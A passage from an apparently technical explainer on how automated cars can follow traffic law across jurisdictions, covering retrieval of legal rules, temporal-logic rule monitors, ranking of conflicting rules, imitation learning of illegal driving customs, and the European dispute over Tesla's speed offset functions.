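|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuned on the law | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Best ordinary retrieval | 0.36 | 0.39 |
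| Retrieval by scene tags | 0.73 | 0.77 |

In this test, lookup worked better than storing the law in the weights, even with ordinary retrieval. The fine-tuning simply trained the model to predict the next word of the legal text, and a method like DriveOPD might do better. Word overlap is also a rough measure, since "must stop" and "must not stop" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. The dataset describes its scenes in a structured format, so the scores do not include errors from a car's cameras.

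The researchers also gave the unaided model questions from the Chinese driving licence exam. It did well when a question stayed close to the law's wording, although it had done badly at deriving instructions from scenes. A model can therefore pass a written test on a country's traffic law and still fail to recognise when a rule applies.

Much of the lookup can happen before the drive. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to more than 1,500 kilometres of mapped roads in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. A car could read these requirements from the map as it reads a speed limit, without waiting for a language model. During the drive, it would still have to check requirements that depend on other road users, such as China's ban on overtaking a vehicle that is signalling a left turn.

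The system also monitored 20 automated driving systems at a competition in China, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles and pedestrians. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the results. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures do not indicate how often the cars would break the law in ordinary traffic.

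### When the law changes

A recent change in Japan shows why it matters where a model's rules are stored. On 1 September 2026, the default speed limit on roads without a centre line, marked lanes or a central barrier fell from 60 to 30 kilometres per hour, as the National Police Agency announced in *生活道路における自動車の法定速度が引き下げられます！！*. Other ordinary roads keep the limit of 60, and a posted limit still overrides the default. The change is meant to reduce collisions with pedestrians and cyclists on narrow streets, according to Fukuoka Now's *Residential Road Speed Limit Drops to 30 km/h*.

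The Japanese handbook in GeoDrive-Bench, published less than three months earlier, gives 60 kilometres per hour as the default for all ordinary roads. A model trained on this handbook with DriveOPD would have learned a limit that is now twice the legal one on many residential streets. Ma and colleagues trained each model in 6 to 8 hours on four graphics processors, so retraining would be cheap, though retesting the model for all six countries would cost more.

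A driving model trained on recordings has a further problem, because those made before September show people driving lawfully at more than 30 kilometres per hour on these streets. The developer would have to remove or correct those examples, or the model would keep learning the old limit.

When a traffic rule changes, the developer of a lookup system can edit one entry. *MILD* (2026), a proposal for software that works alongside a human driver, makes this argument for keeping traffic rules outside the network. It describes rules stored only in a model's weights as brittle and expensive to maintain, because traffic rules differ between markets and change often. It proposes a store of short rule texts with version numbers, from which the software retrieves the entries for the current jurisdiction and situation. A separate check then compares the resulting plan with the same entries, so an inspector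 can see which rule the software used.

Editing the text is not enough if the car cannot tell whether the rule applies, and both designs depend on the cameras for that. Japan's old default speed limit was the same on every ordinary road, but the new one depends on whether the road has a centre line. A car that misses a faded line will drive at 30 km/h where 60 is legal, and one that mistakes a crack or a repair for a line may drive at 60 km/h in a residential street.

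Storing rules in the model avoids search time, the risk of retrieving the wrong passage and the need for a connection to a remote server. Ma and colleagues also found that DriveOPD made models less sensitive to irrelevant text. Their version of InternVL3-8B scored 77.3% with no rule, 78.6% with the relevant one and about 75% with an irrelevant one. They present this stability as a strength, but a model that is little affected by the text it receives may also fail to apply a correction when the law changes.

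Two studies show signs of this problem. After DriveOPD training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75.7% without a rule and 71.6% with the relevant one. Wei and colleagues found that several fine-tuned models gave explanations closer to the reference answers without handbook passages than with them, and suggested that fine-tuning may interfere with the use of retrieved text. Neither study trained a model on one version of a law and then gave it an amended version, which would be the most direct test.

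Until someone runs that test, the evidence favours teaching some types of rule through training and supplying others from outside the model. The meaning of a stop sign rarely changes, a driver needs it immediately, and the models learned it well, at least for the scenes in the training data. Speed limits and other numbers change more often, and the models recalled them poorly even after fine-tuning. A developer can keep these numbers in a dated table or on the map and give the current value to the driving model. In Japan, the table would need the old and new limits and the date of the change, so that a car on a street without a centre line would slow down at midnight on 1 September rather than at its next update.

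## Checking planned manoeuvres against formal rules

A driving model can learn or look up the right rule and still plan a path that breaks it. A rule monitor is a program that checks a planned or driven path against formally written traffic rules. It examines the path rather than the network's weights, so a developer can add one to an end-to-end model without knowing how the model makes decisions.

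### How a monitor works with a learned policy

A monitor that screens plans before the car acts on them repeats these steps:

1. The car looks up its position on a map of legal boundaries and loads the rule set for that jurisdiction.
2. The driving policy proposes one or more paths for the next few seconds.
3. A prediction program estimates where other road users will be during that time.
4. The monitor selects the rules that apply to the scene and scores each path against them.
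5. The car follows a path that passes. If none does, a simpler backup planner looks for a lawful one.

A developer can have the monitor reject unlawful paths or only rank them below lawful ones. Suppose a policy proposes six paths at a red light in New York City, five that turn right and one that waits. A monitor that rejects unlawful paths would remove the five turns, and the car would wait even if the policy rated a turn highest. If all six paths turned, the backup planner would have to supply a replacement.

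Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tested a system of this kind in the CARLA simulator. They had used reinforcement learning to teach the policy common laws, such as those on traffic lights, but not the law that each test introduced. In the first test, one lane was reserved for traffic to the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, and the policy steered into it to pass a slow car. With the monitor running, the backup planner generated eight alternative paths, discarded the unsafe and illegal ones, and moved the car into the right lane instead. Adding the law required a new formula but no retraining of the policy.

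The second test used a Chinese rule that drivers who have overtaken must leave a "necessary safe distance" before moving back. The researchers tried three versions of this distance. One was a fixed 12 metres, another was 18 metres minus 1.5 metres for every metre per second by which the car was faster, and the third was the larger of the two. When the car is 5 metres per second faster, the second version gives 10.5 metres and the others give 12. Under each version, the policy tried to return too early, and the backup planner kept the car going straight.

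If the backup planner finds no lawful path either, the car continues on the last path that passed the check. Liu and colleagues argue that this always keeps the car within the law, but they assume that forecasts of other road users' behaviour are correct. Each test involved only one new law and one other vehicle.

The monitor has to act early enough for the car to respond. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop, so a warning 10 metres before a red light comes too late. The backup planner is also a second driving system that the developer must test in every country, which supports Kendall's objection that hybrid designs add cost and complexity.

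*No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) classifies monitors by the information they use. A fact-based monitor uses only what the car has already done, so it can record an offence but often cannot prevent it. A decision-based monitor also uses the car's own plan. A prediction-based monitor adds forecasts of what other road users will do. It gives the earliest warning, but its result changes whenever the forecasts do.

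### Temporal logic and robustness

Engineers usually write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The German rule on turning right at a red light could begin with this formula:

G( *red light* ∧ *turning right* ∧ ¬*green arrow sign* ⇒ ¬*crossing the stop line* )

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". A second formula would require a full stop before a turn at the green arrow. For New York City, an engineer would replace the green arrow with a sign that allows the turn. In most of the United States, the ban would apply only where a sign forbids the turn. As in a modular system, the engineer can change this one condition without changing the network's weights.

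Linear temporal logic, the simplest temporal logic in common use, describes the order of events and gives a yes or no answer on whether a manoeuvre follows a rule. Metric temporal logic adds time limits. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues use it for the German rule on following distance in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. If another driver cuts in and makes the gap too short, their formula gives the car 3 seconds to restore it.

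Signal temporal logic can also measure by how much a path meets or breaks a rule. This number is the path's robustness, and Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the standard way to compute it. For a simple condition, such as a minimum gap, robustness is the actual value minus the required one. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "Always" takes the lowest score over the whole path, while "eventually" takes the highest. For a rule that the gap *d* must always be at least *d*ₘᵢₙ, this gives

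ρ = minₜ ( *d*(*t*) − *d*ₘᵢₙ )

If the rule requires a gap of at least 50 metres and a plan has gaps of 58, 55, 52 and 54 metres at successive moments, its robustness is 2 metres. Negative robustness means the plan breaks the rule.

A planner can use the score to check whether a small change brings a path closer to compliance. But 2 metres of missing distance and 2 km/h of excess speed can't be compared without some conversion. The standard score also depends only on the worst moment, so a gap that is 3 metres too short gets the same score whether it lasts half a second or ten seconds. Halder and colleagues propose a score that also accounts for duration.

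### A 52-metre gap at 100 km/h

A well-known German rule of thumb sets the minimum following distance in metres at half the speedometer reading in km/h, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. A gap of 52 metres exceeds that by 2 metres. Britain's Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 55.6 metres in two seconds, so a 52-metre gap is 3.6 metres too short.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) quotes the binding German text, which contains no number and requires a "sufficient distance" to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows down or stops. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes half the speedometer reading as a rule of thumb. A gap of 52 metres could therefore be too short in Germany on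 an icy road, so it would be wrong to conclude that the gap is legal there and illegal in Britain.

The British two-second gap is not binding either. Ignoring it is not in itself an offence, although a court may take the Highway Code into account. Yu and colleagues, who devised the method for adapting a British car to America, rate the legal force of rules on a four-point scale. They give the two-second gap a 3, for "desirable", one step below binding law.

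Maierhofer and colleagues formalised the German duty with a braking formula instead of the rule of thumb:

*d*ₛₐfₑ = *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*ₚ²/(2*a*ₚ) + *v* *t*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *a* its strongest braking and *t* its reaction time, while *v*ₚ and *a*ₚ are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. They assume braking of 10 metres per second squared for the car and 10.5 for the vehicle ahead, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both travel at 100 km/h, the formula requires a gap of only about 10 metres. A reaction time of 1 second, which is closer to a human driver's, would raise this to about 30 metres.

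Chinese law requires drivers on expressways to keep at least 100 metres from the vehicle ahead when travelling faster than 100 km/h, and at least 50 metres at lower speeds. The rule as quoted does not specify which distance applies at exactly 100 km/h, and the monitor in *No driver, No Regulation?* uses the shorter one. Under that monitor, a 52-metre gap is 2 metres more than required at 100 km/h but 48 metres too short at 101 km/h.

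| Rule | Minimum gap at 100 km/h | Robustness of a 52 m gap | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, half the speedometer | 50 m | +2 m | Rule of thumb |
| Germany, braking formula | about 10 m | about +42 m | Researchers' interpretation of a binding duty |
| Britain, two-second gap | 55.6 m | −3.6 m | Official advice |
| China, expressway distance | 50 m | +2 m | Binding |

A formal rule set has to record this legal status because the monitor should treat law and advice differently. If the monitor enforced the British advice as law, it would reject every path with a gap below 55.6 metres, and in heavy traffic the car would keep dropping back as other drivers moved into the gap. If the rule set left the advice out, the monitor would have no basis for ranking a 56-metre gap above a 52-metre one. With the rule marked as advisory, the monitor can rank the longer gap higher and still accept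 the shorter one.

### Ranking rules that conflict

A car sometimes can't obey every rule at once. If a broken-down vehicle blocks a lane bordered by a solid line, the car must cross the line or stay behind the vehicle. Engineers can write an exception for this case, but Halder and colleagues point out that listing every possible combination of conflicting rules is often impractical. Many researchers rank the rules instead.

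One way to rank planned paths is to add up weighted penalties for the rules they break. If a collision adds 1,000 points and each metre driven across a solid line adds 1 point, a path with a collision would rank above one that drives 1,001 metres across the line. A strict priority order, or lexicographic order, prevents this. The system compares two paths on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if they tie.

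When rules are strictly ranked, a trivial difference in how badly a plan breaks an important rule can outweigh a large difference for a lesser one. Halder and colleagues round each violation to a limited number of levels, so small differences can count as ties. They then combine the levels into a single number that an ordinary planner can minimise. With three rules and levels from 0 to 3, for example, the number could be 16*q*₁ + 4*q*₂ + *q*₃, where *q*₁ is the violation level of the most important rule. The two lesser rules together add at most 15, which is less than the 16 added by one level of the first.

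In Halder and colleagues' example, a car has to pass a broken-down vehicle. The priority order rules out a path that causes a collision, and ranks a path that passes the vehicle and returns to the lane above similar paths that never return.

Andrea Censi and others proposed a more flexible ranking, called a rulebook, in 2019. As Manas and colleagues describe it, avoiding harm to pedestrians ranks above traffic law, which ranks above local conventions. A rulebook can leave two rules unranked against each other, and it then gives no preference between a path that breaks only the first and a path that breaks only the second. A later version by Xiao and others puts all rules into ranked groups, so any two rules can be compared.

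The ranks may have to change from country to country. Zipper merging, in which cars from two lanes take turns where one lane ends, is a legal duty in Germany, though Manas and colleagues give it as an example of a local convention. Esterle and colleagues add that the German rule contradicts the right of way of traffic on the main carriageway, because the regulations do not state which takes precedence. A driver may not force a merge if others refuse to take turns, and courts often divide the blame after a collision. Whoever writes the formal rules must therefore decide whether zipper merging or right of way ranks higher.

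The method for adapting a British car design to American roads ranks rules by legal force and applies this ranking before the car is on the road. If two conflicting rules have equal force, the designer can prefer the destination's rule, which is why the adapted car drives on the right.

The designer can also choose a general strategy. Under "minimal adjustment", the designer adopts the higher-priority rules and keeps the British rules that do not conflict with them. Under "maximum consistency", the designer follows one country's rules throughout. Under "caution first", the designer keeps every requirement from both countries that does not conflict, such as Britain's requirement for a front number plate, which some American states do not have.

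The method has only one worked example, with eight pairs of rules, and its results depend on correct labels. The example labels the American duty to keep a safe distance as desirable, although Texas and other states make it compulsory. A monitor that used this label might accept an illegally short gap as a minor fault.

### How much traffic law is in formal rules

No country has a complete formal version of its traffic code that a monitor could load. Manas and colleagues found that most projects cover a small part, such as motorway driving or basic rules at junctions, and they call encoding even one full code "daunting". *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) lists even narrower earlier projects, including one on the Vienna convention's safe distance and another on overtaking in Queensland.

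Maierhofer and colleagues present nine rules for German motorways, based on German law, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They first wrote each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then translated it into logic. Esterle and colleagues formalised six rules for dual carriageways and postponed rules on lane choice and right of way.

In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) counted 49 articles in the relevant chapter of China's traffic regulations. They split the 25 that concern driving into 93 more specific rules and selected six for their monitor. Jian and colleagues' language-model system covers more of Chinese traffic law, but it outputs text rather than formulas that a monitor can score.

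A monitor can check the six selected rules fast enough for driving. On a computer in a test truck, each check took about 1.3 milliseconds, and a vehicle at 50 km/h moves less than 2 centimetres in that time. This is hundreds of times faster than the language-model system that Cai and colleagues tested.

### Monitors on recorded human driving

Running a monitor on recordings of human drivers reveals offences and can expose mistakes in the formulas. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways. Only about 37% obeyed all the rules tested. About 63% kept the safe distance and 78% kept to the speed limit. Every vehicle passed the rules on U-turns, stopping and emergency corridors, but the recordings contained no situations that would test these rules.

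The poor result for distance may be partly explained by how much more room a faster car needs. The formula requires only 10 metres when both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, but about 39 metres if the car behind is travelling at 130 km/h instead.

Esterle and colleagues applied their German rules to recordings from Germany and China. The German drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time and the Chinese drivers about 4%. In both countries, roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. When overtaking, the Chinese drivers lacked the required speed advantage of at least 10 km/h far more often than the German drivers did. That threshold comes from a German court ruling about trucks, so some of these violations may reflect only the use of a foreign rule.

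On motorways, the Chinese monitor reported speed violations by 95% of the vehicles it checked and distance violations by 84%. Many of the roads were congested, so drivers could not reach the minimum speeds or keep 50 metres apart. One car was travelling at 55.5 km/h in a lane with a minimum speed of 100 km/h, with a gap of 19.7 metres. At city junctions, where congestion matters less for the rules tested, about 4% of vehicles ran a red light and 2% violated another vehicle's right of way.

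Esterle and colleagues warn that violation rates close to 100% probably indicate an error in the formal rule. For the Chinese speed rule, the likely error is a missing exception for traffic jams. A monitor that used this rule to reject paths would leave the car without a lawful option whenever traffic slowed. The recordings contain no decisions by police or courts, so these percentages measure compliance with the researchers' versions of the law.

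### Vague terms

Traffic law often uses phrases such as "reasonable care" or "sufficient distance", which a program cannot evaluate directly. Courts sometimes supply a number, as with the 10 km/h speed advantage for overtaking trucks. Otherwise, researchers can calculate a limit from braking distances or estimate one from how local drivers behave.

Wenhao Yu and colleagues used recordings to define when a lane change would "impede" the vehicle behind. They looked for cases where that vehicle braked noticeably or moved unusually far from the centre of its lane, and also checked the risk of a collision. They then fitted a minimum distance in metres:

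*d*ₘᵢₙ = 13.6 − 3.4Δ*v*

Δ*v* is the speed of the car changing lanes minus the speed of the vehicle behind, in metres per second. The formula applies for values from −10.7 to 4. Below that range the minimum is 50 metres, and above it the minimum is zero. At equal speeds the minimum is 13.6 metres, and it rises to 30.6 metres if the car changing lanes is 5 metres per second slower.

This limit produced 160 false alarms, missed 8 real cases, and flagged 24% of the lane changes that were acceptable by the researchers' criteria. That rate might be tolerable for warning the planner, but not for issuing fines. For left turns across oncoming traffic, the researchers chose a minimum time difference of 3.4 seconds, which gave 9 false alarms and 42 misses.

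The researchers defend limits based on drivers' behaviour by arguing that drivers will not accept penalties for doing what most people do. They also found that a common safety formula required longer following distances than most drivers kept. But if most drivers follow too closely, a limit based on their behaviour will allow it. The limits are also specific to the drivers in the recordings, so a developer would need new data or court decisions for each country.

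"Reasonable care" is harder to define because it covers situations that nobody listed in advance, such as a ball rolling into the road with a child likely to follow. Engineers can formalise some specific duties, such as slowing down near a school. The monitor should report the rest as unchecked, because a pass would imply that the formulas had covered them.

### Perception errors

A monitor can also be wrong because the software that interprets the sensor data makes mistakes. If the cameras miss a sign that forbids turning on red, the monitor will approve an illegal turn even if its formula is correct. Researchers have used theorem provers, programs that check mathematical proofs, to verify that some rule checkers contain no logical errors, but these proofs do not guarantee that the checkers receive correct information. Monitors may also perform better in tests on drone recordings than they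 would in a car, because a drone can clearly see vehicles that may be hidden from a car.

Suppose the taxi that relied on visual cues and turned illegally about once a day had a monitor that missed one illegal plan in 100. If the model and the monitor failed independently, the taxi would turn illegally about once in 100 days. But if the model turns because the cameras missed a sign, and the monitor uses the same cameras, the monitor will miss all of those turns.

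Developers can make shared errors less likely by giving the monitor a separate source of information, such as a map of signs and stop lines. They can also require a margin larger than the measurement error. If the car measures distance to within 3 metres, a robustness of 2 metres does not establish that the gap is long enough. For uncertain signs, Manas and colleagues describe perception methods that output a set of possible labels that includes the right one with a chosen probability. A monitor could then accept only paths that are lawful under every label in the set.

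*No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that an automated vehicle can ensure that it complies with traffic rules unless other road users break them. This is a reasonable goal when the rules are well defined and the car has accurate information, but the claim is too strong for duties that nobody has formalised or signs that the car has not detected.

### Keeping the rules up to date

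Engineers also need to update the rule sets whenever the law changes. Althoff and colleagues note that many existing systems have traffic rules scattered through the software, and recommend keeping them explicit and in one place. An engineer could then enter a change such as Japan's new default speed limit without searching the rest of the code.

Building rules on one another can reduce the work further. In the Chinese monitor, the overtaking rule uses the lane-change rule, which in turn uses the rule against driving on lane lines, so correcting the lane-line rule also updates the other two. The monitor's developers expect a similar structure to work in other countries because they think national laws differ mainly in their numerical limits. This is too optimistic for duties such as Melbourne's hook turn or Germany's emergency corridor, which need new formulas and may also need new manoeuvres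 in the backup planner.

Public authorities could reduce duplicated work by publishing the rules in machine-readable form. According to Manas and colleagues, in 2021 the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles. The database would still need local entries and regular updates, and someone would have to check that each formula matched the law.

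A new formula can also conflict with an old one. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes writing each rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of possible states with clocks that limit when the system may move between them. Software can run several automata together and search for situations in which no action satisfies every rule. This would let engineers find some conflicts before they install an update, but they would still have to decide which rule should take priority.

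## When local custom and traffic law conflict

A rule monitor can detect that a planned path breaks the law, but the developer still has to decide what the car should do where most local drivers break that law every day. The decision is easier for some driving customs than for others.

### Three kinds of driving custom

Some customs fill a gap in the law. At an unmarked crossroads in Britain, where nobody has priority, drivers settle the order by eye contact or a wave. Ignoring these signals is not an offence, but a car that did so might wait a long time or set off at the same moment as someone else. The developer therefore has a good reason to teach the model this kind of custom, and the law does not discourage it.

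The law tolerates other customs, such as the British headlight flash that invites another driver to go first, without encouraging them. An automated car can respond to such a custom without practising it. It could accept the invitation once its own sensors detect that the road is clear, but never flash its lights at anyone.

Customs that break the law, such as the Pittsburgh left, are harder to deal with. Speeding is the most widespread. According to seminar conclusions published by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023), the share of drivers in Europe who exceed the limit varies by country from 35% to 75% on urban roads, 9% to 63% on rural roads, and 23% to 59% on motorways.

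A model has to expect illegal customs, such as the Pittsburgh left, even if it never follows them. The developer can train the model's forecasts of other road users on everything that people do, and hold the car's own path to a stricter standard. This separation is harder in an end-to-end model, where the same weights may produce both the forecasts and the path.

The developer has to classify each custom for each jurisdiction. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white centre line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. Where the law has no such exception, the same manoeuvre is an offence, even if drivers commonly do it.

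### How imitation learning copies illegal customs

The imitation error contains no term for legality, so leaving a gap for a merging car and driving at 58 km/h in a 50 zone are treated as equally good examples. If most recorded drivers speed on a certain type of road, the model learns to speed there. The developer has to change the data or add a reward if the model is to learn the courteous customs without the illegal ones.

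Removing every recording that contains an offence is simple but wasteful. If 60% of drivers on an open road exceed the limit, the developer loses 60% of the examples from that road. Much of what remains may come from congested traffic, where nobody could speed. The developer can instead lower the recorded speed, for example from 58 km/h to 50, but then the gaps to other cars no longer match the new speed.

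Another method is to choose which drivers the model learns from. Tesla's *Article 39*, its published evidence for European approval, describes a programme in which trained operators manually drove about 3.1 million kilometres in Europe to record "high-quality" examples. This should keep many bad habits out of the training data, but it excludes speeding only if the operators obey the limit, and some people would consider it good driving to keep up with traffic even above the limit.

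Developers can also penalise offences through reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. To preserve the model's other skills, they often add a second penalty for departing from what it learned by imitation. The best policy under both penalties is

π(*a* | *s*) ∝ π₀(*a* | *s*) × exp( *r*(*a*)/β )

Here π₀(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in scene *s* under imitation alone, and *r*(*a*) is the reward, which is negative for an offence. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to human behaviour, and ∝ means "proportional to".

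If imitation makes the model roll through a stop sign 60% of the time and stop fully otherwise, a penalty of β reduces the rolling only to 36%, while a penalty of 5β reduces it to 1%. A mild penalty can therefore produce a model that breaks the rule less often than people do, but still regularly. No penalty helps where the training software fails to detect the offence, for example because its map gives a limit of 50 km/h on a street where the limit is 30.

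### Tesla's rolling stops

A company can also copy an illegal custom on purpose. From 2020, Tesla let some American cars with a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) roll without stopping through junctions where every road has a stop sign, as many American drivers do. A car could do this at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less. In early 2022, after talks with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars and removed the function with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes that the function had caused.

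Rolling slowly through an empty junction does little harm. But people and cameras sometimes miss a cyclist, and a full stop gives them another chance to detect the cyclist. Tesla's safeguard depended on detecting everyone nearby, so it would have failed when the car missed someone, which is when a full stop matters most.

Tesla still used hand-written planning code at the time, so its engineers could switch the behaviour off. An end-to-end model trained to imitate American drivers could learn the same behaviour without anyone deciding to include it.

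### Tesla's two speed functions in Europe

The dispute over Tesla's speed settings in Europe concerns speeding, a much more common offence. The system that the Dutch authority RDW approved in April 2026 included two functions that let the car exceed the speed limit. Speed Offset lets the driver set a margin above the detected limit, originally up to 50%. Contextual Max Speed automatically raises the system's maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic.

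Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, analysed Contextual Max Speed and Speed Offset in June. It described Contextual Max Speed as a way to follow other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Speed Offset sets a maximum speed. The car adjusts its speed to the situation instead of holding that maximum as cruise control would, but it may still exceed the legal limit. On Finnish motorways, the system cannot exceed the national maximum of 120 km/h.

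Traficom also reported the justification for Speed Offset. If the system detects a limit that is too low, the car could travel too slowly for the situation, so the driver needs to be able to correct its speed. Tesla added that a car travelling strictly at the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers exceed it.

Where the limit is 50 km/h, a 50% margin allows 75 km/h and a 10% margin allows 55 km/h. Kinetic energy and braking distance both grow with the square of the speed. The figures in the table are for braking at 4 metres per second squared and exclude the driver's reaction time. The last column gives a car's remaining speed at the point where a car braking from 50 km/h would have stopped.

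| Speed | Kinetic energy compared with 50 km/h | Braking distance | Remaining speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.00 | 24 m | 0 km/h |
| 55 km/h | 1.21 | 29 m | 23 km/h |
| 75 km/h | 2.25 | 54 m | 56 km/h |

If a pedestrian stood just beyond the point where the lawful car stopped, the car braking from 75 km/h would hit them faster than the lawful car was going before it braked. The car braking from 55 km/h would hit them at 23 km/h. Speeding by the smaller margin is much less dangerous, but it still adds danger.

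### Sweden, Finland and the European Transport Safety Council

The Swedish Transport Administration wanted Tesla to remove the car's ability to exceed the speed limit. In a letter of 30 April to the EU committee deciding on approval, it wrote that systematic speeding by automated systems "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits", according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. It said the committee should vote against the system if Tesla kept the function. Sweden's vote is cast by a separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, which had raised concerns with Tesla and RDW but was still working out its position in June.

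Traficom's analysis was more mixed. The agency viewed the system positively overall and pointed out that drivers can already speed in any car, including with cruise control. But it noted that the tolerance makes intentional speeding possible, and that drivers might often use the system for this because speeding is so common in Finland. It also warned that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it wasn't trained for, such as when a driver chooses an exceptionally high speed for the surroundings.

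In a June letter to ministers, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, complained that the system "by design" let drivers set it to help them exceed the limit. ETSC's press release of 29 September, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), objected on legal grounds and called on the European Commission and member states to reject both speed functions.

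In its application, Tesla requested five exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which covers this type of driver assistance. One would let the system adjust its maximum speed to traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit", which amounts to Contextual Max Speed. None of the five mentions a margin set by the driver, so the legal disagreement over Speed Offset is about whether the ordinary rules already permit it. RDW concluded that the system as a whole meets the applicable requirements, but ETSC maintains that Speed Offset does not.

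RDW also defended the system's record, saying that by mid-June nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with it in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That distance, about 600 kilometres per car, is too short to measure an effect on rare, severe crashes. A count of incidents also doesn't show how often the cars broke the speed limit.

### A road test in Brussels

Governments that approved the system mostly relied on the driver remaining responsible. Claims Journal quotes officials in Estonia and Denmark saying this, and the Flemish transport ministry told Reuters that the driver "remains 100% responsible". According to InsideEVs, Tesla also holds the driver responsible when Speed Offset is used, because the human can take over at any time.

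A road test in Belgium gives reason to doubt that drivers can always carry out this duty. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Johanna.be drove about 400 kilometres with the system over three days in July. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches the group tested around Brussels, with an average speed of 44 km/h. *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (Lambert, 2026) puts the share at 55%.

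The car's screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs but often displayed a limit of 50 km/h, so a driver who relied on the displayed limit would have had no reason to intervene. The group also filmed the car trying to overtake cyclists on streets where this is forbidden, though it found the car generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists. The test was short, and the group campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, but the mismatch between the signs and the displayed limit is a specific fault that a regulator could check.

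The car was travelling at 44 km/h, below the 50 km/h limit the system displayed, so it could have been speeding without using an offset or copying other drivers. A smaller Speed Offset would not correct the wrong limit, because the offset is applied to the limit the system detects. If the system detects 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, a 10% offset still allows 55 km/h, at which a car has 3.4 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h.

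### The cut to 10%

On 3 November 2026, RDW approved reducing the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla had requested the change. IT之家 adds that the other speed-related functions are off by default and that the offset now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers who want to exceed the speed limit must therefore set the offset again on every trip.

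The new 10% limit on the offset meets one of the two conditions Germany had set for supporting EU approval. The other was that Tesla rename the product. The change does less to satisfy Sweden's transport administration, which wanted the ability to speed removed. It also does not affect ETSC's legal claim, because a rule against setting the system above the limit would forbid 55 km/h as well as 75. Member states may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), so they may have to decide on the smaller margin before anyone resolves that claim.

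### Driving modes in the United States

American Tesla drivers choose a driving style rather than a percentage. The five modes are Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Just Auto says they range from driving below the speed limit to exceeding it most aggressively. Tesla doesn't offer these modes in Europe.

Before version 14, released in October 2025, drivers in North America could also set their own margin over the speed limit. A columnist for Electrek objected to the removal of this setting. The columnist did not want to drive at exactly the limit while other traffic went faster, but wanted to choose how far to exceed it, and did not consider a preset mode a substitute.

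The European setting is easier to check against the law. An inspector can set the offset to 10% on a road with a 50 km/h limit and measure whether the car stays below 55 km/h. "Hurry" has no such number, so the inspector would have to observe how the mode behaves on many roads and test it again after each update.

### Whether obeying the limit disrupts traffic

Some research supports Tesla's traffic-flow argument. UNECE's *Assessment of speed variance* (2023) summarises a debate in the UN working party on automated vehicles. In that debate, a representative of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented evidence that roads where vehicle speeds vary widely have more crashes. A car that keeps to the limit among speeding drivers could add to this variation.

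In a simple model, greater compliance with a speed limit can make speeds either more or less varied. Suppose a share *c* of the cars on a road travel at the limit of 50 km/h and the rest at 60. The variance of their speeds is 100 × *c*(1 − *c*), which is largest when half of the drivers comply. If compliance rises from 25% to 35%, the variance increases from about 19 to 23, but if it rises from 65% to 75%, the variance falls from about 23 to 19. The average speed falls by 1 km/h in both cases.

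Between 35% and 75% of European drivers speed on urban roads, so speeders are the majority in some places and the minority in others. Where most drivers already comply, another law-abiding car makes traffic speeds more uniform, so Tesla's argument supports keeping to the limit. Where most drivers speed, the first few law-abiding cars make speeds vary more but also lower the average. The Global Road Safety Facility's document includes an ETSC estimate that a 1 km/h drop in average speed on all EU roads would save around 2,000 lives a year. The research on variance doesn't show which effect would be larger, and a correlation between variance and crashes may partly reflect other features of the roads.

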